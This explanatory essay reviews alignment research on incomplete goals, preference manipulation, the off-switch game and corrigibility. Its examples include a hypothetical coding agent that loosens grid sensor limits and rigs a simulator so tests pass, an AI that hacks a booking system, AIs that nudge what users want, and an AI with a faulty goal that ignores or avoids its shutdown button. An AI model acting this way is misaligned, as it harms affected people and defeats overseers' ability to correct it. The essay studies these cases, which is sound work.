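With square roots the user loses about 18% of the best possible utility, which is bad but bearable. The last column replaces each square root with a natural logarithm, which suits things people can't do without. With 36 seconds of backups a month, true utility is already −1.60, and it keeps falling as the time approaches zero. The researchers' second theorem gives the exact condition for losses of this kind. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any given level. When that holds, optimising an incomplete goal can leave the human arbitrarily badly off, provided that something the goal omits can fall far enough. The loss in the square-root case is limited because backup time can't go below zero, and even zero hours lowers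 utility by only a finite amount.

The robot in this model cares only about its stated goal, so it isn't benevolent. But a benevolent assistant that was certain the request covered everything would divide the hours in the same way. The assistant protects the user better when it doubts that the request is complete. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that backups matter as much as the other two tasks, it maximizes expected utility by spending 4 hours on each of those tasks and 1 hour on backups, and true utility is 5.00. In the logarithmic case, even a 10% chance makes it keep about 26 minutes for backups, which gives a true utility of 2.06 and rules out the unbounded loss.

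Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute steady, which works in the model but is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. The other is to let the human revise the goal at regular intervals. If the robot might waste resources arbitrarily, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it is efficient, so that anything it takes from one attribute goes into another, the human can set the goal to whatever matters most at the margin and change it before the balance shifts. In the computer example, "speed and tidiness" is a good goal at 1, 1 and 7 hours, and a bad one from 3, 3 and 3 onwards. Revising the goal works only if the robot moves slowly enough for the human to keep up and does not interfere with the revisions.

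The model assumes harsher conditions than most real tasks involve. Many of the things people value don't compete for the same resources, and real assistants usually stop well short of the theoretical maximum. The result is most worrying for a capable agent that pursues a fixed goal for a long time without anyone checking.

### Knowing the world but not the user

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a better-informed AI is less safe. The agent in the paper knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed goal based on outcomes, not on the acts that lead to them. The goal contains only limited information about what the designer wants.

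In this setting an ignorant agent is harmless. A robot with untrained controls falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit it. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result worse than some threshold between these two, and prove a lower bound on how much information a safe goal must contain:

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × D

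Here p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the outcome it is most likely to achieve, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. The 1/p appears because any single safe outcome may be out of reach, so the goal has to cover a long list of alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs an energy grid's software, with the goal of reducing outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that knew less about the grid could not have done this. Giving an AI more facts without correcting its wrong idea of what people want can therefore make it more dangerous. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they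 call Goldilocks' law, that a moderate amount of optimisation can do better than either none or the maximum.

Whether a safe goal requires too much information to specify depends on the numbers. The researchers suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound can also be modest. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. This is only a minimum, so half a megabyte might not be enough, but the theorem alone can't establish that a safe goal is out of reach. The proof also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. The researchers relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but people, and models trained on what people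 write, generalise about good and bad much more freely.

### The house of cards

Language models learn a great deal about what people want before anyone gives them a goal. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on AI safety work at Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan (2024) describes how this changed the problem. In about 2015, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean up a room wouldn't know to leave a carefully built house of cards alone. Shah, then in Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, worked on how a robot could infer that people care about the house of cards just from seeing it standing there.

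By 2024 Dragan no longer had this worry. A robot in that position can use Google's model Gemini to infer that the person probably wants to keep the house of cards. Dragan now worries that developers have no reliable way to extract this knowledge from a model and make it the model's objective. Instead, they train the model with a reward model, a learned estimate of what people approve of, and people's approval can be a poor guide. Suppose a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's reservation. A user who sees only the confirmation will approve. Training can also teach a model that using some emojis or persuasion is good without teaching it that using a lot is bad.

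Dragan considers it promising to ask the model what people want and use the answer, but gives an example of the difficulty. A model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if really improving their lives was hard and costly. It answered no when it had to explain its answer, but yes when it could answer only yes or no. Dragan also favours keeping a model uncertain about what people want, rather than having it commit to a single best guess. That would help where the feedback is incomplete, but not where it is consistently wrong.

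If Dragan is right, many cases that look like ignorance are closer to Soares's opiate AI, which more knowledge would not correct. Dragan's argument is convincing for common sense, which millions of people have written down, but less so for knowledge about one person. More training data would not reveal that a user treasures the third of six drafts, a fact the user may never have mentioned to anyone.

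### Goals the user has not formed yet

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that people often approach an AI before they have worked out what they want, and work it out by doing the task. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water for him and falls asleep, and the room floods because the broom never stops. In a "Fantasia interaction", the AI treats a half-formed request as complete and makes decisions the user hasn't got to yet.

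Someone who is burnt out, for example, may ask for advice on being more productive. A helpful assistant produces a detailed schedule, and the person never considers why they are tired. Jo and colleagues describe three ways such exchanges go wrong. The AI may carry out a task before the user's goal has formed, leave the user pleased now but worse off later, or fix the user's thinking around its first suggestion. They propose a score for the first of these, adding up over the conversation

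e × (1 − c) × B

where e is how firmly the AI commits to one way of doing the task, c is how clear the user is about the goal, and B is the revision this causes later. Suppose an AI writes a whole essay (e = 1) that takes 5 hours to put right. If the user's clarity was only 0.2, the score is 4. If it was 0.9, the score is 0.5, because the user already knew what the essay was for.

Asking questions is of limited help, because most methods for training systems to ask them assume that the user has a settled answer. Jo and colleagues tried two systems built to work better with users. CollabLLM often produced finished work before the user had made the important decisions, and Star-Gate tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. These were informal trials on realistic scenarios in writing, education and advice, and they don't establish how common these problems are.

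Jo and colleagues propose that the AI work out which stage of the task the user has reached and offer help suited to it, such as questions about the main idea early on and a full draft once there is an outline. It would weigh the expected harm of a wrong response against the burden of gathering more information, including the user's impatience. The same request can call for different responses. A student who asks for the solution to a maths problem may need to learn the method, while an engineer with the same problem just needs the answer. Many users prefer quick results with little effort, and an AI that makes them reflect first may be serving them well or merely being paternalistic. Jo and colleagues acknowledge this tension and leave the balance to future studies. They expect early execution to matter most for agents that send emails or spend money, because those acts may be impossible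 to undo.

This is a problem for the idea of true utility itself. True utility is defined as what the user would want after time to think, but an AI that does the thinking for them removes the process that would have produced an answer, even if it has all of Gemini's common sense. The user might also be able to reach more than one answer, in which case the AI's first draft helps determine which one they reach.

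### Help that changes what the user wants

Wei Dai raised a larger version of this worry in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. A helpful AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement can't keep up, or invent pleasures they can't resist. By looking for what its users like most, it could in effect be searching for cases where their judgement fails. If a user asked it for a moral argument, it might also produce one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

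Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People's quick reactions may fail in unfamiliar conditions, but people can also reason explicitly, and that has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Dai replied that reasoning and intuition can fail together, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that even human persuaders can overcome both. Dai's examples make it hard to rely on reasoning as a safeguard against a much better persuader, though they don't show that an AI trying to help would become such a persuader by accident.

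An AI that aims to satisfy whatever its user wants at the time has a reason to change what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decision-making so that a person's preferences can change over time and the AI's actions can affect that change. Existing training methods may then systematically reward questionable influence. Suppose that in Dragan's example of the full restaurant, the user values a meal there at 10 and a meal next door at 4. An honest AI books next door. Another AI also books next door, but talks the user into believing it is just as good, so that by dinner time the user values it at 10. The second AI did better by the user's preferences at dinner, but both achieved 4 by the original preferences.

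Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulate a gentler kind of influence. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward, while random outside influences push the value of each option up and down. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four at similar rates. The researchers then add a truthful AI that recommends whichever option seems best for the person and slightly raises its value each time. The nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet one option gradually crowds out the rest. This is partly because random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 times the size of one push, while 10,000 nudges in the same direction add up to 50 times the size of one random push. An AI that relies only on the person's starting values reduces the effect but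 doesn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI can shift any value does preserve the choices.

The simulation leaves out much that would resist this change in real life, such as boredom, friends with other tastes or a rival AI. The simulated person also ends up with more reward, judged by their own changed values. Mitelut and colleagues still count the outcome as a harm because they want AI systems to protect agency as a separate goal, and they define agency as having valuable future options and being able to achieve them. Someone who cares only about satisfied preferences could see nothing wrong with the same result.

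That disagreement affects every attempt to say when help becomes corruption. One contribution to *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that what counts as corruption under one ethical system counts as improvement under another. Comparing people with how they would have turned out without AI also gets harder as people and AI become more entangled. Some signs are easier to check in particular conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, looks for AI that gives confident moral verdicts when it could help users clarify their own values, or that tells them what they ought to prioritise. A well-meaning assistant could do either without noticing, because a user who has adopted its opinion will sincerely agree with it.

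### People the user's utility leaves out

An AI that serves only its user can be unsafe for everybody else, even if it knows the user perfectly. Suppose the large folder is on a shared disk and belongs to a colleague. Deleting it is worth +10 to the user and −60 to the colleague. If the user would object on learning whose folder it was, an AI that deletes it has misjudged the user's true utility. But if the user knows and doesn't care, the user's utility really is +10, and an AI that serves only the user will delete the folder even if it knows what the colleague will lose.

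Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to this case too, if the full list of attributes is everything that anyone in a society values and the goal is one user's true utility, which depends on only some of them. An AI that optimises that utility without limit will drive anything the user is indifferent to down to its lowest level if it competes with something the user wants. Most people care about others to some extent, which makes the omissions less severe. But Gabriel notes that some preferences are malicious, and in those cases harm to other people is part of what the user wants.

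*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has mostly focused on a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider the goals and well-being of other people. One option, which Gabriel cites as John Stuart Mill's harm principle, is to let users direct their AI freely unless this would harm someone else. Mitelut and colleagues would have the AI estimate how each act affects the future options of everyone involved. They admit that this is far too much to compute and suggest checking acts against a list of basic human rights instead.

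Under either rule, the AI must sometimes refuse its user, and it must also know more. The user can at least answer questions about what they want, but the colleague who owns the folder may not know that the agent exists.

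## Why an AI that knows its ignorance may defer

No AI will know everything about its user's wishes or the people its actions affect, but that doesn't have to make it dangerous. If its probabilities reflect what it doesn't know, an AI that simply aims for the best expected result for its user will often choose a safe action or ask first.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard example in 1991, and *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes it. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

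The philosopher Michael Zimmerman put numbers on the case, which Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, reports. A complete cure is worth 50, partial relief 40, no treatment 0 and death −100. If drug A is certain to give partial relief, the expected utilities are:

| Jill's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 |
| Drug B | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 |
| Drug C | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 |
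| No treatment | 0 |

Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs is better. A doctor who tried to maximise the chance of prescribing the best drug would choose B or C and kill half of such patients. The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman, 2006) values the safe drug at 75 and the others at 100 or −100, so the safe drug has an expected value of 75, compared with 0 for each of the others.

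The better choice depends on Jill's probabilities. With Zimmerman's numbers, drug B becomes the better choice once Jill is more than 14/15 (about 93%) sure that it is the cure. At 95%, its expected utility is 42.5. If she has good evidence for that 95%, prescribing B is reasonable. If she has only convinced herself of it and the real odds are still even, prescribing B will kill half her patients, even though she is trying just as hard to help them.

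Philosophers disagree about whether Jill does the right thing by prescribing A. Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences, so if B happens to be the cure, she ought to prescribe B. Prospectivists hold that the right act is the best one given the agent's limited information. Mason defends a version of prospectivism that uses the beliefs and probabilities a reasonable agent would have in the circumstances. On that view, an AI that can only delete the folder or leave it alone acts rightly if it deletes the folder on a well-founded estimate of 10% risk, even on the unlucky disk. An AI that put the risk at 1% for no good reason couldn't use the same defence.

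Feldman objects that expected utility is much harder to work out than the example suggests. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, alone or in combination, and each choice has a huge number of possible outcomes. Every outcome needs a value and a probability. An AI can do more arithmetic than a doctor, but it too can compare only the acts and outcomes it has identified.

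Sometimes an agent has no probabilities to work with. Smith imagines another doctor, Harry, who knows the worst possible outcome of each of three options but not how likely it is. The patient could lose the use of a foot if Harry does nothing, or the use of a hand if he gives either of two treatments. A reliable colleague tells Harry that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks Harry could still sensibly do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is the least bad. But on the figures Smith gives for what the colleague might know, doing nothing has an expected value of −24, while one of the treatments has an expected value of 7.

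### The off-switch game

An AI often has something better than Jill's safe drug, because it has a user who can answer questions. Researchers study this situation with assistance games, models in which a human and an AI share the human's payoff and the AI must learn what that payoff is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out the three principles behind these games: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

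An agent that is sure of its goal may resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a very simple assistance game used to study when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The robot is considering one act, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

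- **Act.** It goes ahead without consulting the human, for example by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
- **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.
- **Wait.** It tells the human what it would like to do. The human then either lets it proceed, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Waiting is a form of deference, since it leaves the decision to the human. The argument that waiting is the best choice has four steps.

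1. Without the human, the robot can get E[U], the expected value of U, by acting, or 0 by switching itself off. The better of these is max(E[U], 0).
2. A rational human who knows U lets the robot proceed when U is at least 0 and stops it when U is negative. The payoff from waiting is therefore U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0).
3. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the average of U and at least as large as 0:

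E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

4. If the robot thinks U might be positive and might be negative, waiting is strictly better. Compared with acting, it avoids the harmful cases. Compared with switching off, it keeps the beneficial ones.

For the disk-cleaning agent, U is +10 with a probability of 90% and −60 with a probability of 10%. Deleting the folder without asking is worth 3. If the agent asks, the user approves the deletion of junk and refuses the deletion of needed work, so asking is worth

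0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

If the user loses 1 from being interrupted, asking is still worth 8. The agent should ask as long as the user loses less than 6 from the interruption, since 6 is what the user loses from the agent's ignorance about the folder. On a disk where one such folder in five holds needed work, an agent that didn't ask would leave the folder alone and get 0. Asking is then worth 8, because it lets the agent clear junk safely.

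The argument holds even when the robot is only slightly unsure. In an example from Russell that Neth (2025) discusses in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but asking is still worth slightly more than booking at once, 40.5 compared with 40.

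The switch is valuable because a human's decision to press it is connected to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human with lightning, which might also shut a robot down but whose strikes are unrelated to U. If a coin toss answered the disk agent's question, waiting would be worth 1.5, half the expected value of deleting the folder at once, so the agent would do better not to wait. A robot that treats its user's decisions as random has the same reason not to wait.

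### What a question is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known version in 1967, and others proved similar results. Neth gives the theorem in this form, where E is a piece of evidence the agent might receive and A is an act:

Σ P(E) × max EU(A given E) ≥ max EU(A)

The left side is the value the agent expects if it looks at the evidence and then picks the best act given what it finds, and the right side is the value it expects if it picks an act now. The agent never expects free information to make it worse off, because it can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway.

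Suppose Jill could run a free test to find out which drug is the cure. A perfect test would raise her expected utility from 40 to 50, so it is worth 10. A test that is right 95% of the time is worth 2.5. One that is right 90% of the time is worth nothing but would do no harm, since the drug it picked would have an expected utility of only 35 and Jill would prescribe drug A regardless.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities by conditionalisation, the standard rule for taking new evidence into account. It also assumes that learning is free and leaves the agent's options and utilities unchanged. A question can break the last condition by changing what the user wants, as when Rob's proposal gives Alice the idea of an expensive hotel.

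### What the result assumes

The case for deference in the off-switch game rests on several assumptions of its own, and the disk example shows how each one matters.

The argument for deferring assumes that the agent shares the user's payoff. An agent that cared only about free space would value every deletion at +10, whatever was in the folder. Deleting at once would be worth 10 to it, and asking first would be worth only 9, because the user would sometimes say no. So it would have a reason not to ask, even if it knew more about the user's wishes.

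An agent's beliefs are *calibrated* if things it considers 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. An agent that wrongly puts the risk at 1% expects 9.9 from asking, before subtracting 1 for the question itself, and 9.3 from deleting, so asking no longer seems worth it.

The case for deferring assumes a rational and better-informed human, so the user must know what is in the folder and answer accordingly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI loses nothing by always deferring to a rational human who has all the relevant information the AI has observed, even if neither of them knows everything. That guarantee fails when the AI has seen something important that the human hasn't.

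*Cheap questions.* The original game makes asking free. At a cost of more than 6 per question, the disk agent should delete without asking.

Designers can't get around these conditions by making an AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer and chooses how uncertain to make it. More uncertainty gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait, but the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Beyond that point, more uncertainty makes it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it has many options. A disk agent that thought any folder might be valuable would be safe, but it would give the user a list of every folder on the disk.

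The game also assumes that the human is the only source of information about U. If there are other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. In the disk example, this could be as harmless as opening the folder before deleting it. It is more worrying when the robot is powerful and has to keep people from interfering while it investigates.

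### When the human makes mistakes

Real users misread questions, approve things without looking and change their minds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. Letting the child switch the car off would be a bad idea, because the car knows what it should do and the child's decision would be almost no evidence that the car was driving badly.

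Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model an erring human as someone who makes the right decision with some probability and otherwise makes the wrong one. Suppose the disk agent's user answers wrongly with probability e, whatever is in the folder. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 60 = 9 − 15e

Asking the user is better than deleting without asking, which is worth 3, as long as the user gives the wrong answer less than 40% of the time (e < 0.4).

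Wrong approvals and wrong refusals have different effects. If the user approves every request, asking is worth 3, the same as deleting without asking, so it protects nothing but does no harm beyond the interruption. If the user wrongly refuses to delete junk more than two thirds of the time, asking is worth less than deleting without asking. An agent that expects that many wrong refusals therefore has a reason to bypass its user, while one that expects automatic approval has little reason either to ask or to bypass.

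More generally, let G be the expected benefit of the good cases and L the expected harm of the bad ones, with G larger than L so that the agent would otherwise act. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, asking is better when the error rate is below

L / (G + L)

For the folder, G is 9 and L is 6, which gives the 40%. An agent that expects its act to do little harm will defer only if the person checking it rarely makes mistakes.

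Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model, in which the human is "noisily rational" and errs mainly when little is at stake. The chance that the human approves an act worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more random decisions. At β = 10, the disk agent's user refuses to delete junk 27% of the time but approves the loss of needed work only about once in 400 times, and asking is worth 6.6. At β = 100, the answers are close to random and asking is worth 2.6, so the agent deletes the folder without asking. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

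σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises as U rises. Waiting is therefore most attractive when the robot is unsure about its plan and the human tends to approve plans that are good for them and reject those that aren't. It becomes less attractive as the robot grows more confident that its plan is good.

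Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg's model for unrealistically treating an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst result, and for using a robot that never learns about the human's preferences. In their own version, the human first makes choices between options, and the robot learns from them. They prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is rational, but that if the human's rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. A system that commits to a single best guess, as standard neural networks do, fails this requirement. They also show that people can look irrational when they aren't. Someone forced to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently on different days, and a robot may mistake this for poor judgement.

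*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders from a human, learns the human's preferences from them, and decides each time whether to obey. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can sometimes do better than follow the latest order by combining the evidence from many orders. For example, a user who has told an agent fifty times to keep tax records may carelessly order it to delete the folder that contains them. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. The more erratic the human, the more the robot could eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it took to learn what the human wanted.

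Blind obedience therefore has drawbacks, but Milli and colleagues still recommend that robots err toward it for now. Their proofs assume that the robot has a correct model of the human, and a robot whose model omits something the human cares about will disobey too often. One partial safeguard is to have the robot infer preferences from the human's orders alone, without prior expectations. If the human is noisily rational, such a robot is at least as willing to follow the first order as any other robot that acts on inferred preferences.

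### Neth's objection

Russell has called the off-switch result a step towards "provably beneficial AI". Neth argues that the proof depends on assumptions too strong for real systems, and that without them an AI may fail to defer even when it is trying to serve its user.

One problem is that an AI might not value learning. Designers may want an AI to give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes, as people often do. But under some decision theories that allow this, an agent will sometimes refuse free information because it might be misleading. Even an agent that maximises expected utility may doubt that it will process the answer correctly, since exact conditionalisation is too demanding for computers in general and any physical system can malfunction. Neth points out that any such doubt, however small, creates some situation in which the agent should refuse free information. This rules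 out a proof that covers all cases, but a small doubt makes little difference to the disk agent, which expects to gain 6 by asking.

Misleading answers are a more practical problem. In the example where Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is between −10 and 90, suppose there is a small chance e that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants. Rob may mishear, or Alice may be lying or deceiving herself. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob does better to book without asking if e is above about 1.2%. At 2%, asking is worth 39.7.

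Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice at that error rate, as long as he didn't have to obey her. Good's theorem concerns an agent that hears the evidence and then chooses freely, whereas a robot that defers gives up the choice. If Alice said no, Rob would think there was an 84% chance that she didn't want the hotel. But she could lose at most 10 and gain as much as 90, so booking would have an expected utility of about 2.8, and Rob would book it anyway.

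Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Rob not to defer to an unreliable answer if his initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the robot would let people decide. If the robot's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

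Neth also considers the reply that failures to defer would be rare. There is little reason to expect this, because people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. Programming the robot to assume that people never mislead it wouldn't help much, since an AI needs to understand human psychology accurately for many of its tasks. Even a single failure could be catastrophic if the act is irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

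Neth is right that the theorem guarantees much less than it first appears to, but how much this matters depends on the case. In the hotel case, Rob has almost nothing to gain by asking, since even a perfect answer improves the result by only 0.5. If his beliefs are accurate, Alice loses very little when he doesn't ask, and at a 2% error rate she is slightly better off. The folder, with its 40% threshold, is a much stronger case for deference. An AI with accurate beliefs will tend to ask when a mistake would be serious and people can give useful answers. The danger is that an AI will mistake a decision like the folder for one like the hotel and act without asking.

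Benavoli and colleagues propose making obedience to a shutdown instruction independent of this calculation by giving the instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. A disk agent built this way would stop when told to, however sure it was that the folder was junk. But an agent that sees no reason to ask may delete the folder before the user knows there is anything to stop.

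## When the AI does not know what it is missing

The disk-cleaning agent asks about a folder because it thinks there is a 10% chance that deleting it would destroy work the user needs. If the agent's probabilities don't reflect how little it knows, it may not ask, even if it cares just as much about the user.

### Overconfidence

If asking a question lowers the user's payoff by 1, an agent that puts the risk at 1% expects a payoff of 9.3 from deleting the folder and 8.9 from asking first, so it deletes the folder. But the true risk is 10%, so deleting gives the user 3 on average, while asking first would give 8. The agent's goal and arithmetic are fine, but its estimate of the risk is wrong.

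If the folder is junk, the agent frees the space whether it asks or not. Asking changes the outcome only if the folder holds needed work, in which case it spares the user a loss of 60. An agent that estimates the probability that it does at q therefore calculates that asking is better than deleting by 60q − c, where c is the loss from asking the question.

| Agent's estimate of the risk | Value it expects from deleting | Value it expects from asking | What it does | What the user really gets on average |
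|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 3.0 | 8.0 | Asks | 8 |
| 5% | 6.5 | 8.5 | Asks | 8 |
| 2% | 8.6 | 8.8 | Asks | 8 |
| 1% | 9.3 | 8.9 | Deletes | 3 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 9.0 | Deletes | 3 |

The agent stops asking when it estimates the risk at less than 1/60, or about 1.7%. Underestimating the risk fivefold does no harm here, but underestimating it tenfold leaves the user worse off by 5 per folder. On the disk where one such folder in five holds needed work, an agent that still estimates the risk at 1% leaves its user worse off by 11 per folder, because deleting is worth −4 there and asking is worth 7.

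The agent with the 1% estimate would ask if an interruption reduced the user's payoff by only 0.5. It would also ask if it knew that the potential loss was 600 instead of 60, so a moderately overconfident agent may still be careful when it knows the stakes are high. But neither change would lead the agent to ask if it estimated the risk at zero.

Experience may not correct the error quickly. At the true risk of 10%, an agent can delete ten folders in a row without destroying anything important about 35% of the time. It may also never find out about the losses it causes if the user doesn't notice them or blames something else.

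### A shutdown button that the AI ignores

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error of this kind can defeat a shutdown button. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the kind of assistance game on which the off-switch game was based. In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe act, worth 1 to the human, and a risky act, worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ represents part of the human's preferences. Only the human knows its value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky act is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and the AI is supposed to work out which from the human's orders.

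One time in ten, however, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the AI believes that the risky act is worth 2 + 52θ. That formula makes the risky act worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe act's 1. If the human orders the safe act, the AI can only interpret the order as a mistake, since its formula gives nobody a reason to want the safe act, so it takes the risky act anyway. One game in twenty combines the faulty formula with θ = 1 and ends at −50, and these games alone lower the average by 2.5. Even if all the other games go as well as possible, the human averages about −1 and would do better not to run the AI.

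Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty AI has no more reason to obey the button than the order. Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the AI to stop when told. The human can now order the safe act and press the button if the AI does something else. This gives 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

That repair fails if the AI can avoid reaching the point where the button works, since the faulty AI expects to lose by being stopped. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it is working properly. A more delicate fix, known as utility indifference, gives the AI exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing. In Carey's simple version, this works if the AI loses a little by avoiding the button, but fails if it gains a little, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else.

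A reversed sign looks more like a wrong goal than a gap in knowledge, and it is debatable whether this AI is benevolent. But Carey notes that a mistaken starting belief causes the same problem, and an AI with the right goal can have a mistaken belief. The proofs that favour deference assume that the AI's beliefs about the human are correct given the evidence. That assumption is least likely to hold when something has gone wrong inside the AI, which is when people most need a shutdown button.

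Milli and colleagues showed that a robot can sometimes serve people better by disobeying them. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command in such cases is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey does. They can both be right, because Milli and colleagues' proofs are about a robot with a correct model of the human, while Carey's robot has a faulty one. But a robot with a faulty model cannot tell, using only that model, which case it is in.

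### Possibilities the agent has never considered

Decision theorists use "unawareness" to mean that an agent has never thought of a possibility. This is worse than overconfidence, in which the agent has thought of the possibility but gives it too little weight.

Milli and colleagues had suggested testing a robot's model of its user by having the robot obey for a while, then letting it act independently only if it predicts the user's orders well. Carey imagines an AI that can't tell two acts apart, one good and one bad. It watches the human choose the good act repeatedly, predicts this perfectly, and passes the test. Then it starts acting independently and does the bad one every time. A disk agent might do this if it had a single concept of "removing" a folder, while its user was always careful to move folders to the recycle bin rather than erase them permanently.

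Unawareness can also make an agent with otherwise sensible probabilities miscalculate. Suppose the disk agent has considered only junk and needed work, but one folder in 200 holds a database that a running program depends on, and deleting it costs the user 1,000. If these folders would otherwise have been junk, deleting is really worth

0.895 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −2.05

The agent still calculates +3. Evidence may not help it either, because conditionalisation multiplies existing probabilities, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. The agent has to come up with the new possibility some other way.

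In this example, the agent might still avoid the mistake because it asks about the folder for another reason, the 10% risk to needed work. Asking gives the user a chance to mention the database, though the user may not know about it either. An agent that sees no risk at all would not ask, so the user would not get that chance.

An agent can be given an extra category for "something I haven't thought of", but it must then estimate how likely and how bad that something is, with nothing to base the numbers on. If it assumes a 1% chance of losing 60, it will hardly behave differently, whereas a 1% chance of losing 10,000 will stop it from ever deleting anything without asking, even obvious rubbish.

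Carey concludes that the deference theorems make an AI safe only if the AI is uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values takes far too much computation, so designers will have to use approximations, and any approximation can leave something out.

### Fully updated deference

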